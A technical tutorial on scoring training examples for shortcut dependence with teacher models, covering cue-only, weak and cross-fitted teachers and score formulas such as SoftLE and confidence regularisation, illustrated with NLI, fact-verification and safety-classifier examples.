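# Scoring training examples for shortcut dependence with teacher models

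## What a shortcut score measures

A shortcut score estimates how well a model could predict a training example's label from surface features of the text, such as a particular word, the format or the length, without working out what the text means. The best-known scores come from research on language understanding between 2020 and 2024, in which researchers looked for training examples that lead a classifier to learn unreliable rules. Researchers usually get a score by first training one model and then looking at how it predicts each example.

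Suppose a company trains a classifier to sort messages to a chatbot into harmful and harmless. The training set holds 20,000 messages. The word "kill" occurs in 1,000 of them, and annotators labelled 980 of those harmful. A classifier can then do very well with a crude rule: if the message contains "kill", answer "harmful". The rule gets only 20 messages wrong, a tenth of a percent of the whole set, so a test set from the same source would hardly reveal it. Then a programmer asks how to kill a Python process. (The question is a stock one. It comes from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming words in them, which *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) uses as a stress test.)

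The word "kill" is a surface cue, a feature of the input that is correlated with a label in the data but does not determine it. The rule is a shortcut, a prediction rule that relies on a surface cue and fails when the cue does not match the label. The programmer's question is a cue-contradicting example because its cue points to the wrong label. A classifier that keeps flagging such questions because of the word is cue-driven.

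Something similar happens with real data. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined a widely used collection of about 86,000 tweets and found a correlation of 0.67 between swear words and the label "toxic". A classifier trained on the collection reached 94% accuracy but flagged 65% of the non-toxic tweets that contained swear words. Some of those may be annotators' mistakes, since Zhou and colleagues found many wrong labels in the test set. Swearing is also some evidence of toxicity, and accuracy fell to about 90% when they trained a classifier to rely less on it. Still, a classifier that flags about two thirds of harmless swearing relies too heavily on swear words. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports similar false alarms from a recent guard model (a classifier that screens text for a chatbot) on harmless uses of "charge", "punish" and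 "burn it down", though a fair number of those apparent errors also came down to debatable labels.

Even a rare cue can become a shortcut. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) planted actors' names in reviews so that each name was paired with one sentiment. When 1% of the training data contained such a name, the classifier misjudged every test review that paired the name with the opposite sentiment. Even 0.1% had a clear effect.

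Reading 20,000 messages to find such words is slow, and the next cue may be harder to spot than "kill". The company therefore trains a first model, the teacher, records its prediction for each message and turns the predictions into shortcut scores. It may then use the scores to train a second model, the student, for instance by giving high-scoring messages less weight. A full-input teacher receives the whole message, and researchers presume that it has learned the shortcuts along with everything else. A cue-only teacher receives just the suspected cues or one part of the input. *DBR* (2025), for example, gives its teacher only the shortcut words.

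High scores go to messages where cue and label agree. Each of the 980 harmful messages containing "kill" has the right label, but as a group they are a problem because they reward relying on the cue. A cue-driven teacher misclassifies the 20 messages that contradict the cue, so they score low, even though they are the most important ones for training the student.

### Confidence and the two meanings of "hard label"

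Most scores start from the teacher's confidence, the probability it gives to a class. A classifier with K classes first computes one raw number per class, the logit $z_k$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\sigma(z)_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The results are positive and add up to one. If the teacher's logits for a message are 3 for "harmful" and 0 for "harmless", its confidence in "harmful" is about 0.95. With logits of 1 and 0 it is about 0.73. The teacher picks the same class both times, so anyone who records only the class loses the difference. (Confidence is also only the model's own number. Nothing guarantees that a classifier is right 95% of the time when its confidence is 0.95.)

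"Hard label" has two meanings in the literature. It usually means the answer in the training data, one class with no probabilities attached. *Soft-Label Dataset Distillation and Text Dataset Distillation* (2019) uses it in this sense, contrasting it with a softmax output, which spreads probability over all the classes. In knowledge distillation, where a student learns from a teacher's outputs, it can also mean the class the teacher picks. *One Student Knows All Experts Know* (2022) describes "hard-label distillation" in which the student treats the teacher's top class as a true label. *Distilling Double Descent* (2021) describes a teacher "making hard predictions" and notes that such a teacher supplies no confidence scores.

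"A teacher with hard labels" could mean a teacher trained on hard labels or one whose predicted classes, rather than its confidence, determine the score. *Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding* (He, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposes SoftLE, which trains the teacher on hard labels but computes its score, called "shortcut degree", from the teacher's softmax confidence. AFLite, a filtering method that Zhou and colleagues tried on their tweets, doesn't use confidence. It trains many simple linear classifiers on different portions of the data, tests each on examples outside its portion, and discards the examples that most of them classify correctly. Some scores use both confidence and predicted classes. *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (Du, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2021) proposes one with a component that is zero whenever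 an early snapshot of the model and the finished model pick different classes.

Here, "hard label" means the class in the training data, and "hard prediction" means the class a model picks, without its confidence. A single teacher's hard prediction is either right or wrong, so it can only sort examples into two groups. A finer score from hard predictions requires several teachers, as in AFLite. Confidence gives a finer score from one teacher, but training on hard labels pushes the scores together near 1. The usual training loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the confidence in the labelled class. This loss is about 0.31 at $p = 0.73$ and 0.05 at $p = 0.95$, and it keeps falling as $p$ approaches 1, so training keeps raising the teacher's confidence on examples it already gets right.

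### The datasets

Most of the evidence on shortcut scores comes from two tasks, neither of which has to do with harmful text.

MNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The model reads a premise and a hypothesis and answers "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". To collect the dataset's 433,000 pairs, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017, *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*) showed crowd workers premises from ten genres of English. For each premise, they asked the workers to write one hypothesis that must be true, one that must be false and one that could be either.

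HANS is a challenge set for models trained on MNLI, built so that a known shortcut gives wrong answers. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) generated 30,000 pairs from templates in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. In half of the pairs, the hypothesis does not follow from the premise. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". The models they trained on MNLI answered "entailment" almost every time, so their accuracy on that half was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing.

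The task in FEVER is to decide whether evidence from Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or does not settle the matter. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, had annotators write 185,445 claims by altering Wikipedia sentences, and their alterations left wording that correlates with the correct answer. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* that 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the training set are in refuted claims. They also trained BERT, a small pre-trained language model that researchers often turn into a classifier, on the claims alone. It reached 61.7% accuracy, against 33.3% for guessing.

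Schuster and colleagues responded with the symmetric set, in which the claim alone does not predict the label. For example, one original pair has the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor and evidence supporting it. They wrote a second claim, that he is an American actor, with its own supporting evidence. Pairing each claim with the other's evidence gives two refuted pairs, so every phrase in a claim occurs equally often under both labels. A BERT classifier with access to the evidence scored 86.2% on ordinary FEVER pairs with these two labels and 58.3% on the newly generated ones. Schuster later released a second version with new cases, 708 pairs for tuning and 712 for testing, which is why papers often report two symmetric results.

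### Predictable examples and reliant models

A shortcut score measures how well one particular teacher predicts one example. A high score is not by itself evidence that a classifier uses the shortcut, because the classifier is usually a different model from the teacher.

A definition from another field helps to separate the two. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, split a model's input into a core feature and a spurious feature. During training the spurious feature carries information about the target that the core feature lacks; once the model is in use, it carries none. Both conditions concern the data and no model comes into them. Shortcut learning requires something further, namely a predictor that relies on the spurious feature. (The definition fits text a little loosely. If the meaning of a message fully settles its label,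 then no word can add information beyond the meaning, and yet a classifier can still latch on to the word.)

How well part of an input predicts the label is often a poor guide to how much a full-input model relies on that part. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) argue that when a model succeeds with only part of the input, such as the hypothesis without the premise, this shows only that the part contains information about the label. To test full-input models, they replaced the premise with one from a random other example. The right answer is then almost always "neutral", so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its answer. On MNLI, the best hypothesis-only model reached about 62%, against 35% for always giving the most common answer, and the full-input models neglected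 the premise, changing only 47% to 82% of their answers, depending on the model. In reading comprehension, partial-input models beat the same sort of baseline by even more, 32 to 71 points, yet the full-input models changed their answers over 95% of the time. Predictability alone would have wrongly suggested that the reading comprehension models neglected more of their input than the MNLI models did.

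The swap does not catch every shortcut. As Elazar and colleagues point out, a model that judges by word overlap would pass it easily, because two random sentences share few words.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, built cue-contradicting examples by hand. Working partly with SNLI, an older relative of MNLI, they chose examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple bag-of-words model had got right. They then rewrote the premise to change the correct answer and left the hypothesis and its cues alone. RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, was trained on the full pairs and got roughly 73% of the 300 rewritten examples right, but only 42% of those that changed from "neutral" to "entailment". The title is therefore a bit strong, but RoBERTa usually overrode cues that had been enough for a weaker model.

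Two models can also learn different shortcuts from the same data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested BERT and RoBERTa on ten selected surface cues in MNLI. They had a language model edit the cue out of an example while keeping the correct answer the same, then checked whether the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. BERT relied on nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on "always" or "every" in the premise combined with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although that combination multiplies the odds of its label by ten in the data. The edits sometimes removed several cues at once, so the measured effect of any single cue is an upper bound. A high shortcut score from a BERT teacher is therefore misleading about RoBERTa if it comes from a cue that RoBERTa ignores.

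The tweets show the same gap for harmful text. Besides AFLite, Zhou and colleagues tried DataMaps, which sorts examples by a model's confidence in the labelled class over the course of training. The correlation between swear words and toxicity rose from 0.67 to 0.77 in the easy third of the data, so the sorting did pick out tweets where swearing predicted the label. It fell to 0.58 in the hard third, yet a classifier trained on that third showed little improvement on false alarms over swearing. The classifier trained on the easy third raised fewer false alarms, though it was weaker overall. Zhou and colleagues suspect that wrong labels contributed to this.

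Their study is a rare case of per-example scores in harmful-text detection. He and colleagues tried SoftLE only on MNLI and FEVER. Two recent papers on guard models, *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* and *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), check for reliance on alarming words by running the finished classifier on the harmless prompts of XSTest, which gives no score to any training example. Someone who wants to use shortcut scores on a safety classifier therefore has to supply the missing link, and the work goes in this order:

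1. Train a teacher, either on the full input or on the suspected cues alone.
2. Compute a score for every training example, preferably with a teacher that did not train on that example (this is cross-fitting), since a model can be confident about a text simply because it has memorised it.
3. Check the scores. High-scoring examples should contain cues that go with their labels, and cue-contradicting examples should score low.
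4. Test the safety classifier itself on cue-contradicting examples, or edit the cue out of a text and see whether the decision changes. Only this step measures reliance.
5. Look for bias from the teacher. A teacher that never learned a cue gives low scores to examples full of it, and a student that trains on the teacher's outputs can take over the teacher's shortcuts.

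## Choosing and training the teacher

A useful teacher predicts well where a shortcut works and badly where it fails. If the company's teacher classified every message correctly for the right reasons, it would be as confident about the programmer's question as about a real threat, and its scores would not separate the two. A teacher that had learned nothing would not separate them either. To get a useful teacher, researchers can withhold part of the input, or provide all of it and limit how much the model learns. They can also fully train an ordinary classifier. This takes the least thought, but the scores are nearly useless without some precautions.

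### Cue-only teachers

A cue-only teacher can take as input half of each example, a bag of words (which records the words in a text but not their order) or just a list of suspect words. For the company, a single yes-or-no feature would be enough, recording whether the message contains "kill". Since 98% of messages with the word are harmful, the teacher would learn to give "harmful" a confidence of about 0.98 whenever the word occurs. The correct label would therefore get 0.98 on the 980 harmful messages and 0.02 on the 20 harmless ones. The teacher could not memorise the exceptions, because its input would be the same for all 1,000 messages.

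Building a teacher for a cue that involves two sentences takes a little more work. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) built one that follows word overlap, the shortcut that HANS exposes, by training a simple classifier on hand-designed features of each MNLI pair, such as the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. They scored each example by the probability this classifier gives to the correct label.

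The drawback is that someone has to guess the cue first, and the scores cover only that cue. A teacher with a broader input, such as a bag of words, will give high scores to many messages that contain no misleading cue, because the words "build", "pipe" and "bomb" are good evidence that a message is harmful.

*DBR* automates the search for suspect words. The recipe is:

1. Train BERT on the whole training set for 12 epochs (passes through the data).
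2. For each example, measure how much each word contributes to the probability of the correct label.
3. Keep the three words with the highest values.
4. Train a one-layer network on those three words alone, for one epoch, with 1,000 to 3,000 examples.
5. Check its accuracy on 10,000 other examples. Guessing would give about 33% on a three-class task.

Step 2 uses a method called Integrated Gradients. Let $x$ be the vectors that represent the words of the text, $x_0$ a blank input of all zeros, and $f_y$ the model's probability for label $y$. The attribution is

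$$g(x) = (x - x_0)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_x f_y\!\left(x_0 + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x_0)\right)$$

The method moves from the blank input to the real text in $m$ small steps and averages how sensitive the probability is to each word along the way. Each word gets a vector, and the length of that vector is the word's attribution. (A length has no sign, so a word that counts heavily against the label ranks as high as one that counts for it.)

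The resulting teacher reached 97.25% on MNLI with 2,000 training examples and 95.68% on FEVER with 3,000. These figures look too high, although *DBR* treats them as a success. BERT reached 84.5% and 85.6% on the two development sets using both full sentences, and a teacher that sees only three words from those sentences should not do better.

The most likely explanation is that the label leaked into the small network's input. Step 2 selects words that affect the probability of the *correct* label, so the selection already depends on the label. The BERT model that selects them has also made 12 passes over those examples, and the 10,000 test examples come from the same training set. If the vectors for the three words come from that BERT model too, they may carry information about the rest of the sentence. The small network also gets only about 110 updates (2,000 examples in batches of 18),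 which is very few for reaching 97% unless its input nearly reveals the label.

Anyone copying the recipe should therefore choose the words with a model that did not train on the example, compute the attribution for the class that model predicts, and represent each word by its identity alone. The teacher's accuracy is then a meaningful check. The best hypothesis-only model that Elazar and colleagues tested reached about 62% on MNLI, so a three-word teacher near that accuracy would be more believable than one at 97%.

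Even a clean version will pick up some words that matter for the task, so a person still has to read the word list. *DBR* gives the example of a film review whose most influential word is "excellent", which a sentiment classifier should use.

### Weak teachers

If nobody can name a cue, the teacher has to learn it from the full input. A model with few parameters tends to do so because it can learn mostly simple patterns. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) trained TinyBERT, which has about 4 million parameters, on all of MNLI. It reached 67% accuracy, while the 110-million-parameter BERT they used as the student reached about 84% with ordinary training. On HANS, TinyBERT almost always answered "entailment", so it was right on 99.8% of the pairs where the hypothesis follows from the premise and on 0.4% of the others.

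Sanh and colleagues then sorted 1,000 training examples on which TinyBERT was confident and wrong. In 43% of them it had answered "contradiction" and the hypothesis contained a negation. In another 43% it had answered "entailment" and the two sentences shared at least five words. Both are well-known shortcuts in MNLI, and nobody had pointed TinyBERT at either. (The categories came from earlier research, so the other 14% could hide cues that no one had looked for. Words like "dull" and "boring" also seemed to attract the answer "contradiction".)

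A teacher can also be too strong. Sanh and colleagues trained students to correct the mistakes of teachers with 4.4 to 41.4 million parameters. Up to a point, larger teachers produced students that did better on the HANS pairs where word overlap misleads. With the largest teacher, the student got 97% of those pairs right, but only 3% of the pairs where overlap gives the right answer, and its 28% accuracy on MNLI was worse than guessing. The teacher was confident and correct on so many examples that the student learned mainly from the few the teacher got wrong. Those examples often contradict the shortcut, so the student learned something close to the reverse shortcut.

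Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, kept the full-size BERT and cut the data instead. For MNLI they trained it on 2,000 random examples for three epochs, then used it to score the roughly 390,000 examples it had not trained on. For an easier task, deciding whether two questions are duplicates, 500 examples and four epochs were enough. They chose these settings with two rules:

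- Accuracy on the unseen training examples should be around 60% to 70%.
- More than 90% of the predictions should have a confidence above 0.9.

Neither rule requires knowing the cue or having a challenge set. Together they select a model that is often wrong but almost always confident, as a model following a crude rule would be. The accuracy range can be misleading for a safety classifier, though, because if 70% of the messages are harmless, a teacher that always answers "harmless" scores 70%. Averaging the accuracy on the two classes avoids this problem.

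A model trained on 2,000 random examples might depend on which examples it happened to get, so Utama and colleagues trained ten of them. Overall accuracy stayed between 61% and 65%. They also split the MNLI development set by whether a simple word-overlap model got the example right. Their teachers scored 79% to 85% on the easy part and 56% to 59% on the hard part, a stable gap. Because even 56% is well above chance, the teachers had learned part of the real task along with the shortcuts, and a high score from them does not always mean a shortcut. One run failed and guessed at random, but such a failure is easy to spot and the run can be repeated.

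A teacher trained on too little data can miss a shortcut that the finished classifier follows. A sample of 2,000 of the company's messages would contain about 100 with "kill", of which about two would be harmless, and that is enough to learn that shortcut. But a cue that occurs in 0.1% of messages would appear only about twice in the sample, and *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* found clear effects from cues that rare. A small model trained on all the data is more likely to learn such a shortcut.

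### Early snapshots

An ordinary model may also serve as a weak teacher if training stops early enough. *Learning from Failure* (2020) reports that networks learn to rely on a misleading cue only when it is easier to learn than the real task, and that they do so most during early training. Du and colleagues therefore use the model after its first epoch as the teacher.

Some theory now supports using a snapshot from early in training as the teacher. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) use a standard approximation for very wide networks, in which the remaining error on each feature shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $t$ is time and $\lambda$ is a constant specific to the feature. They show for a simple linear network that features shared by a large group of examples have a larger $\lambda$, so the network learns them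 faster. If the shortcut's $\lambda$ is ten times that of the real signal, the error on the real signal is still at 63% when the error on the shortcut has fallen to 1%. A snapshot from that point would make an excellent teacher because it has learned the shortcut almost fully and much less of the real signal.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a similar result for a small nonlinear network. In their task, the correct label depends on whether two inputs differ, and a third input matches the label in most examples. The network learns the third input first, exponentially fast. If the match is close to perfect, accuracy on the exceptions goes to zero, even with enough data to learn the real rule if the shortcut were absent. With a weaker match, their early evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the real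 rule but also keeps the shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) describes the same order in coloured images of digits, where a network learns the colour quickly and later relies mainly on the shape.

It is hard to know when to stop training the teacher. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, measured how much this matters on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Stopping the teacher at exactly the right time gave the student 79% accuracy on the group of photographs where it does worst, compared with 68% without that precision. They also compared published results for Just Train Twice, a method that relies on an early snapshot. Its average worst-group accuracy over four datasets was 76.2% when people had labelled the groups in a validation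 set and 58.9% when they had not. Such labels help in choosing the stopping point, but people can only make them if they already know the cue.

An early snapshot also makes low-confidence predictions. After Utama and colleagues trained BERT on 5,000 examples for one epoch, most of its predictions had a confidence of around 0.4, barely above the 0.33 of an even split over three classes. They therefore preferred several passes over fewer examples.

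### Converged teachers and memorisation

A full-input teacher can be trained to convergence without a stopping rule or a guess about which cue is the shortcut. It can also have the same architecture as the classifier the company will use, which makes it more likely to learn the same shortcuts. He et al. trained BERT this way for five epochs, then used it to score the examples it had been trained on.

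The drawback is that such a teacher is highly confident in most of its predictions, even when the shortcut does not help. By the time it started to converge, its confidence was above 0.9 for more than 90% of its predictions on ordinary FEVER examples and about 80% of those on the challenge sets, where the shortcut does not help. He et al. take this difference as evidence that confidence tracks shortcuts. That may well be true on average, but the gap is only about ten points, and most challenge examples still score above 0.9.

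The problem is worse on examples the teacher trained on, because the teacher can lower its loss by memorizing the exceptions. Suppose that partway through training, the company's teacher gives each of the 980 harmful "kill" messages a confidence of 0.95 in its label, and each of the 20 harmless ones only 0.05. The loss is about 0.05 for a harmful message and 3.0 for a harmless one, so the 980 harmful messages contribute about 50 in total and the 20 exceptions about 60. Training can therefore reduce the loss most by fitting those 20, and a large network can fit them one by one without learning anything about how people use the word. The programmer's question then gets a confidence near 1, just like the threats.

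Several studies of images and other data report the same problem. *Echoes* (2023) found that the biased teachers in earlier methods overfit to training examples that contradict the shortcut, and that this hurt the students. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, notes that after convergence the loss no longer distinguishes these examples from those that fit the shortcut.

However, Lim and colleagues found that shortcut features still have the larger influence on the output after convergence. Examples without the shortcut can reach almost zero training loss while the model still gets similar examples outside the training set wrong. So evidence of the shortcut remains, but it appears in errors on new examples rather than in the training loss.

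Kumar identifies memorised predictions by disturbing the inputs slightly. Memorised predictions often flip, while those that rest on a shared rule tend to stay the same. Using the flips to rebalance the training data raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups. The method needs only two predictions per example and no second training run, but it is less obvious what a small, harmless disturbance to a sentence would be.

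### Cross-fitting with five folds

The more general remedy is never to score an example with a teacher that trained on it. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) uses the standard procedure in another field and calls the distortion it prevents "own-observation bias". With the company's 20,000 messages it would go like this:

1. Shuffle the messages and divide them into five folds of 4,000, with the same share of harmful messages in each. A fold will contain about 200 messages with "kill", including about four harmless ones.
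2. Train a teacher on folds 2 to 5. Leave fold 1 out of everything, including the choice of when to stop.
3. Run this teacher on fold 1 and record the probability of every class for each message.
4. Start again from a fresh model, leaving out fold 2, and continue until each fold has had its turn.
5. Compare the five teachers. If one is much less accurate or much more confident than the others, retrain it, since its scores would not be comparable with theirs.
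6. Put the five sets of predictions together. Every message now has exactly one.

The teacher that scores the programmer's question has trained on about 784 harmful "kill" messages and 16 harmless ones, but not on the question itself. If the teacher relies on the word, it will now get the question wrong. This method requires five training runs on 80% of the data, equivalent to about four full runs, which is a trivial amount of compute for a small teacher.

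Cross-fitting removes memorisation, but it does not make a good teacher worse at the task. Pezeshki and colleagues reckon that an ordinary Waterbirds model would classify roughly half of the cue-contradicting photographs correctly even without having trained on them. Their method, XRM, therefore makes the teachers more reliant on the cue as they train. Two networks each train on a random half of the data and predict the other half. When a network confidently gets a held-out example wrong, the method may replace the example's label with the wrong answer, so that the network training on it learns the mistake. With $K$ classes and confidence $p$ in the wrong answer, the probability of replacement is

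$$\left(p - \frac{1}{K}\right)\cdot\frac{K}{K-1}$$

With two classes, the probability of changing a label is 0.90 at a confidence of 0.95 and 0.46 at 0.73. After training, any example that either network gets wrong goes into the cue-contradicting group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.1% with these groups and 86.5% with human-labelled groups. Performance fell when Pezeshki and colleagues removed either the held-out halves or the label changes.

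On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, the effect of the XRM groups depended on the training method. A method that concentrates on the worst group reached 72.2% accuracy with the XRM groups, against 66.6% without any. When the method instead cut all groups down to equal size, using the XRM groups lowered accuracy from 65.4% to 44.6%.

XRM also assumes that the easy pattern is the wrong one. Pezeshki and colleagues built a version of the coloured digits in which colour is the real signal and shape is the shortcut. Ordinary training reached 75% accuracy on it, and XRM reached 40%. The pooled training data for this version is indistinguishable from the data for a version where shape is the real signal, so no choice of teacher could have shown which signal was real. Someone has to use knowledge of the task to decide, for example, that "kill" is a poor reason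 to call a message harmful.

### What the teacher must not see

The teacher should receive only information that the finished classifier will also have. Datasets often include fields for the source, the annotator or an identification number. If all the messages from one source are harmful, a teacher that sees the source field can infer their labels from it and give them all high scores, whatever the text contains.

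Utama and colleagues showed how quickly a model can learn a shortcut by putting a digit in front of the hypothesis in 30% of the MNLI examples. In most of those examples, the digit encoded the correct label. Early in training, BERT was right on nearly all test examples with the correct digit and wrong on nearly all with a misleading one.

Near-duplicates cause a less obvious leak. If one message is in fold 1 and a lightly edited copy is in fold 2, the teacher for fold 1 has in effect trained on the message, and cross-fitting no longer prevents memorisation, so the copies should go into the same fold. The same caution applies to any model that helps prepare the teacher's input. AFLite, for instance, represents each text by numbers from a larger model. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) trained that model on a random 10% of the data, then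 discarded that portion.

The exception is when the source or the repetition is itself the suspected cue. If all the harmful messages came from one website and share its formatting, which the finished classifier will also receive, a cue-only teacher given just the source field shows how well the source predicts the label. If hundreds of harmful prompts open with the same template, they should be spread over all the folds. If they were all in one fold, the only teacher that scores them would not have seen the template in training, and they would get low scores despite containing the cue.

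### Matching the teacher to the situation

If the teacher returns only a class, without a confidence, a graded score requires training it many times, as in AFLite. *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023) describes a small version that is easy to copy, with 20 classifiers and a cut-off at 80% correct predictions. This method will not work with a commercial service trained by someone else, because the teacher has to be retrained.

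| Situation | Teacher | How to train it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue known | Cue-only, with features designed for that cue | On all the data; memorisation is hardly possible with a few simple features | Misses every other cue |
| Cue suspected | Cue-only, with part of the input or a list of suspect words | On a few thousand examples for one epoch; choose the words without using the label of the example | Some of the words may be good evidence |
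| Cue unknown | Full-input but weak: a small model, or a large one with little data | Score only examples outside its training data, with five folds if all the data is needed | Learns part of the real task, and may miss rare cues |
| Only hard predictions available | Many simple classifiers | On random subsets; count how often they get each held-out example right | Coarse scores, and many training runs |

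## Computing the score from the teacher's output

After cross-fitting, the company has a probability of "harmful" and of "harmless" for each of its 20,000 messages. The simplest shortcut score is the probability of the correct label. Most published methods process the probabilities further to suit how they train the student, and small choices in that step can change whether the programmer's question gets a low or high score.

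To compare the formulas, suppose the teacher relies on the word "kill" and labels both a real threat and the programmer's question "harmful" with 0.98 confidence. If the company wants to give high-scoring messages less weight, the threat should score high and the question low.

### SoftLE: moving part of the label to a dummy class

SoftLE leaves an example alone unless the teacher's confidence $\sigma$ is above a threshold of about 0.9. Above the threshold, He and colleagues compute the shortcut degree as

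$$s = \log_\alpha(\sigma + \beta)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. They then move a share $s$ of the label to an extra "dummy" class, so the MNLI label [0, 1, 0] becomes [0, 1−s, 0, s]. No example really belongs to the dummy class. The finished student ignores it and picks the most probable of the three real classes. The student also trains on ordinary hard labels for two epochs before it gets the softened ones.

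The constants determine how the score behaves between 0.9 and 1. The first two pairs in this table are only illustrations. He and colleagues used the third pair, which appears in an appendix to their preprint but not in the published paper.

| α | β | Score at confidence 0.91 | Score at confidence 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 1.48 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

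With the first pair, the score hardly depends on the confidence, so every example above the threshold loses almost the same share of its label. With the second pair, a message with a confidence of 0.91 keeps 90% of its label and one with a confidence of 0.99 keeps only 10%. He and colleagues wanted to spread out the top tenth of the confidence scale and lower the label of an example with very high confidence to about 0.6. In the published paper, they illustrate the method with the label [0, 0.6, 0, 0.4], which corresponds to a confidence of about 0.97.

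The logarithm isn't essential. It is nearly a straight line between 0.9 and 1, and with the preprint's constants each extra hundredth of confidence adds about 0.02 to the score. Other constants should be checked, because the score is negative if $\sigma + \beta$ is below 1 and can exceed 1 if $\alpha$ is smaller than $1 + \beta$. For example, with the second pair and a threshold of 0.88, a confidence of 0.89 gives a score of −0.11 and an invalid probability of 1.11 for the correct class.

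The threshold also creates a jump. A message at 0.899 keeps its full label, while one at 0.901 loses about a quarter of it. He and colleagues tried five thresholds from 0.86 to 0.94 and chose 0.88 for FEVER and 0.90 for MNLI because these worked best against shortcuts. A safety classifier would need its own search, which requires some examples that contradict the cue.

A bigger problem is that the formula doesn't specify which class the confidence refers to. The natural reading is the class the teacher picks, whether or not it is correct. The threat and the programmer's question then both score 0.42, and the question loses 42% of its "harmless" label. The question should keep its full label, because it is one of the few messages that could teach the student to ignore the word. He and colleagues would rarely have run into this problem, because their teacher had trained on the examples it scored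 and would have classified most of them correctly. With cross-fitting, it affects every message the teacher misclassifies. Using the probability of the correct label instead fixes this. For the question, that probability is 0.02, far below the threshold, so its label stays intact.

It is also not obvious why the dummy class should help. Suppose the student fits a softened label perfectly and outputs [0, 0.58, 0, 0.42]. When the dummy class is removed, the remaining probabilities rescale to [0, 1, 0], so the student still assigns all its probability to one real class. Any benefit must come from how the student trains rather than from the target itself. Perhaps the student learns to associate the cue partly with the dummy class, and removing the class removes that association. He and colleagues argue instead that softening weakens the link between the cue and the label, which forces the student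 to use other features, but they don't address the rescaling.

### Confidence regularisation: flattening the probabilities

Another way to make the student less certain is to spread some of the probability over the other real classes. Utama and colleagues introduced this in *Mind the Trade-off* as confidence regularisation. It uses two models besides the student. A cue-only teacher supplies the score $b$, which is the probability it gives to the correct label. An ordinary full-input model of the same size as the student supplies the probabilities $p$, and the score determines how much to flatten them:

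$$S(p, b)_j = \frac{p_j^{\,1-b}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k^{\,1-b}}$$

At $b = 0$ the probabilities don't change, and at $b = 1$ every class gets the same probability. For example, if $p = [0.98, 0.01, 0.01]$ and $b = 0.5$, the exponent is 0.5, so the formula takes square roots, which gives about 0.99, 0.1 and 0.1. Dividing by their sum, 1.19, gives about [0.83, 0.08, 0.08]. The order of the classes stays the same for any $b$ below 1.

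Raising $p_k$ to the power $1-b$ is the same as multiplying every logit $z_k$ by $1-b$, because $p_k$ is proportional to $e^{z_k}$. Knowledge distillation usually divides the logits by a "temperature" $T$ to make the teacher's output less extreme. Here $T = 1/(1-b)$, so a score of 0.5 means a temperature of 2 and a score of 0.98 means 50.

The cue-only teacher gives the correct label a probability of 0.98 for the threat and 0.02 for the question. If the full-input model gives it 0.98 for both, the student's target drops to 0.52 for the threat, barely above chance, and stays at 0.98 for the question, as the company wants. The student still trains on every threat, but training does little to make it confident about those that can be identified from the word alone.

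Some of those threats deserve more confidence than 0.52. If a message contains "kill" and also describes a murder plan in detail, the formula flattens its target just as much. The formula treats being predictable from the cue as a reason for doubt, even when the rest of the message supports the same label.

Utama and colleagues train the student only on the flattened probabilities, without the original labels, so it matters which of the two models the company cross-fits. Suppose the full-input model has not trained on the programmer's question and wrongly gives "harmful" a probability of 0.98. The low score leaves that output almost unchanged, and the student learns the mistake. The score should therefore come from a teacher that did not train on the example, and the probabilities to be flattened should come from a model that trained on it.

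### LTGR: cue words and early learning

Du and colleagues reuse the flattening formula in their method, LTGR, but replace the cue-only teacher's probability with a score from two other measurements. One of them, $u$, records whether the model relies on words that are both frequent and associated with a label. They rank words by local mutual information:

$$\mathrm{LMI}(w, y) = p(w, y)\cdot\log\frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}$$

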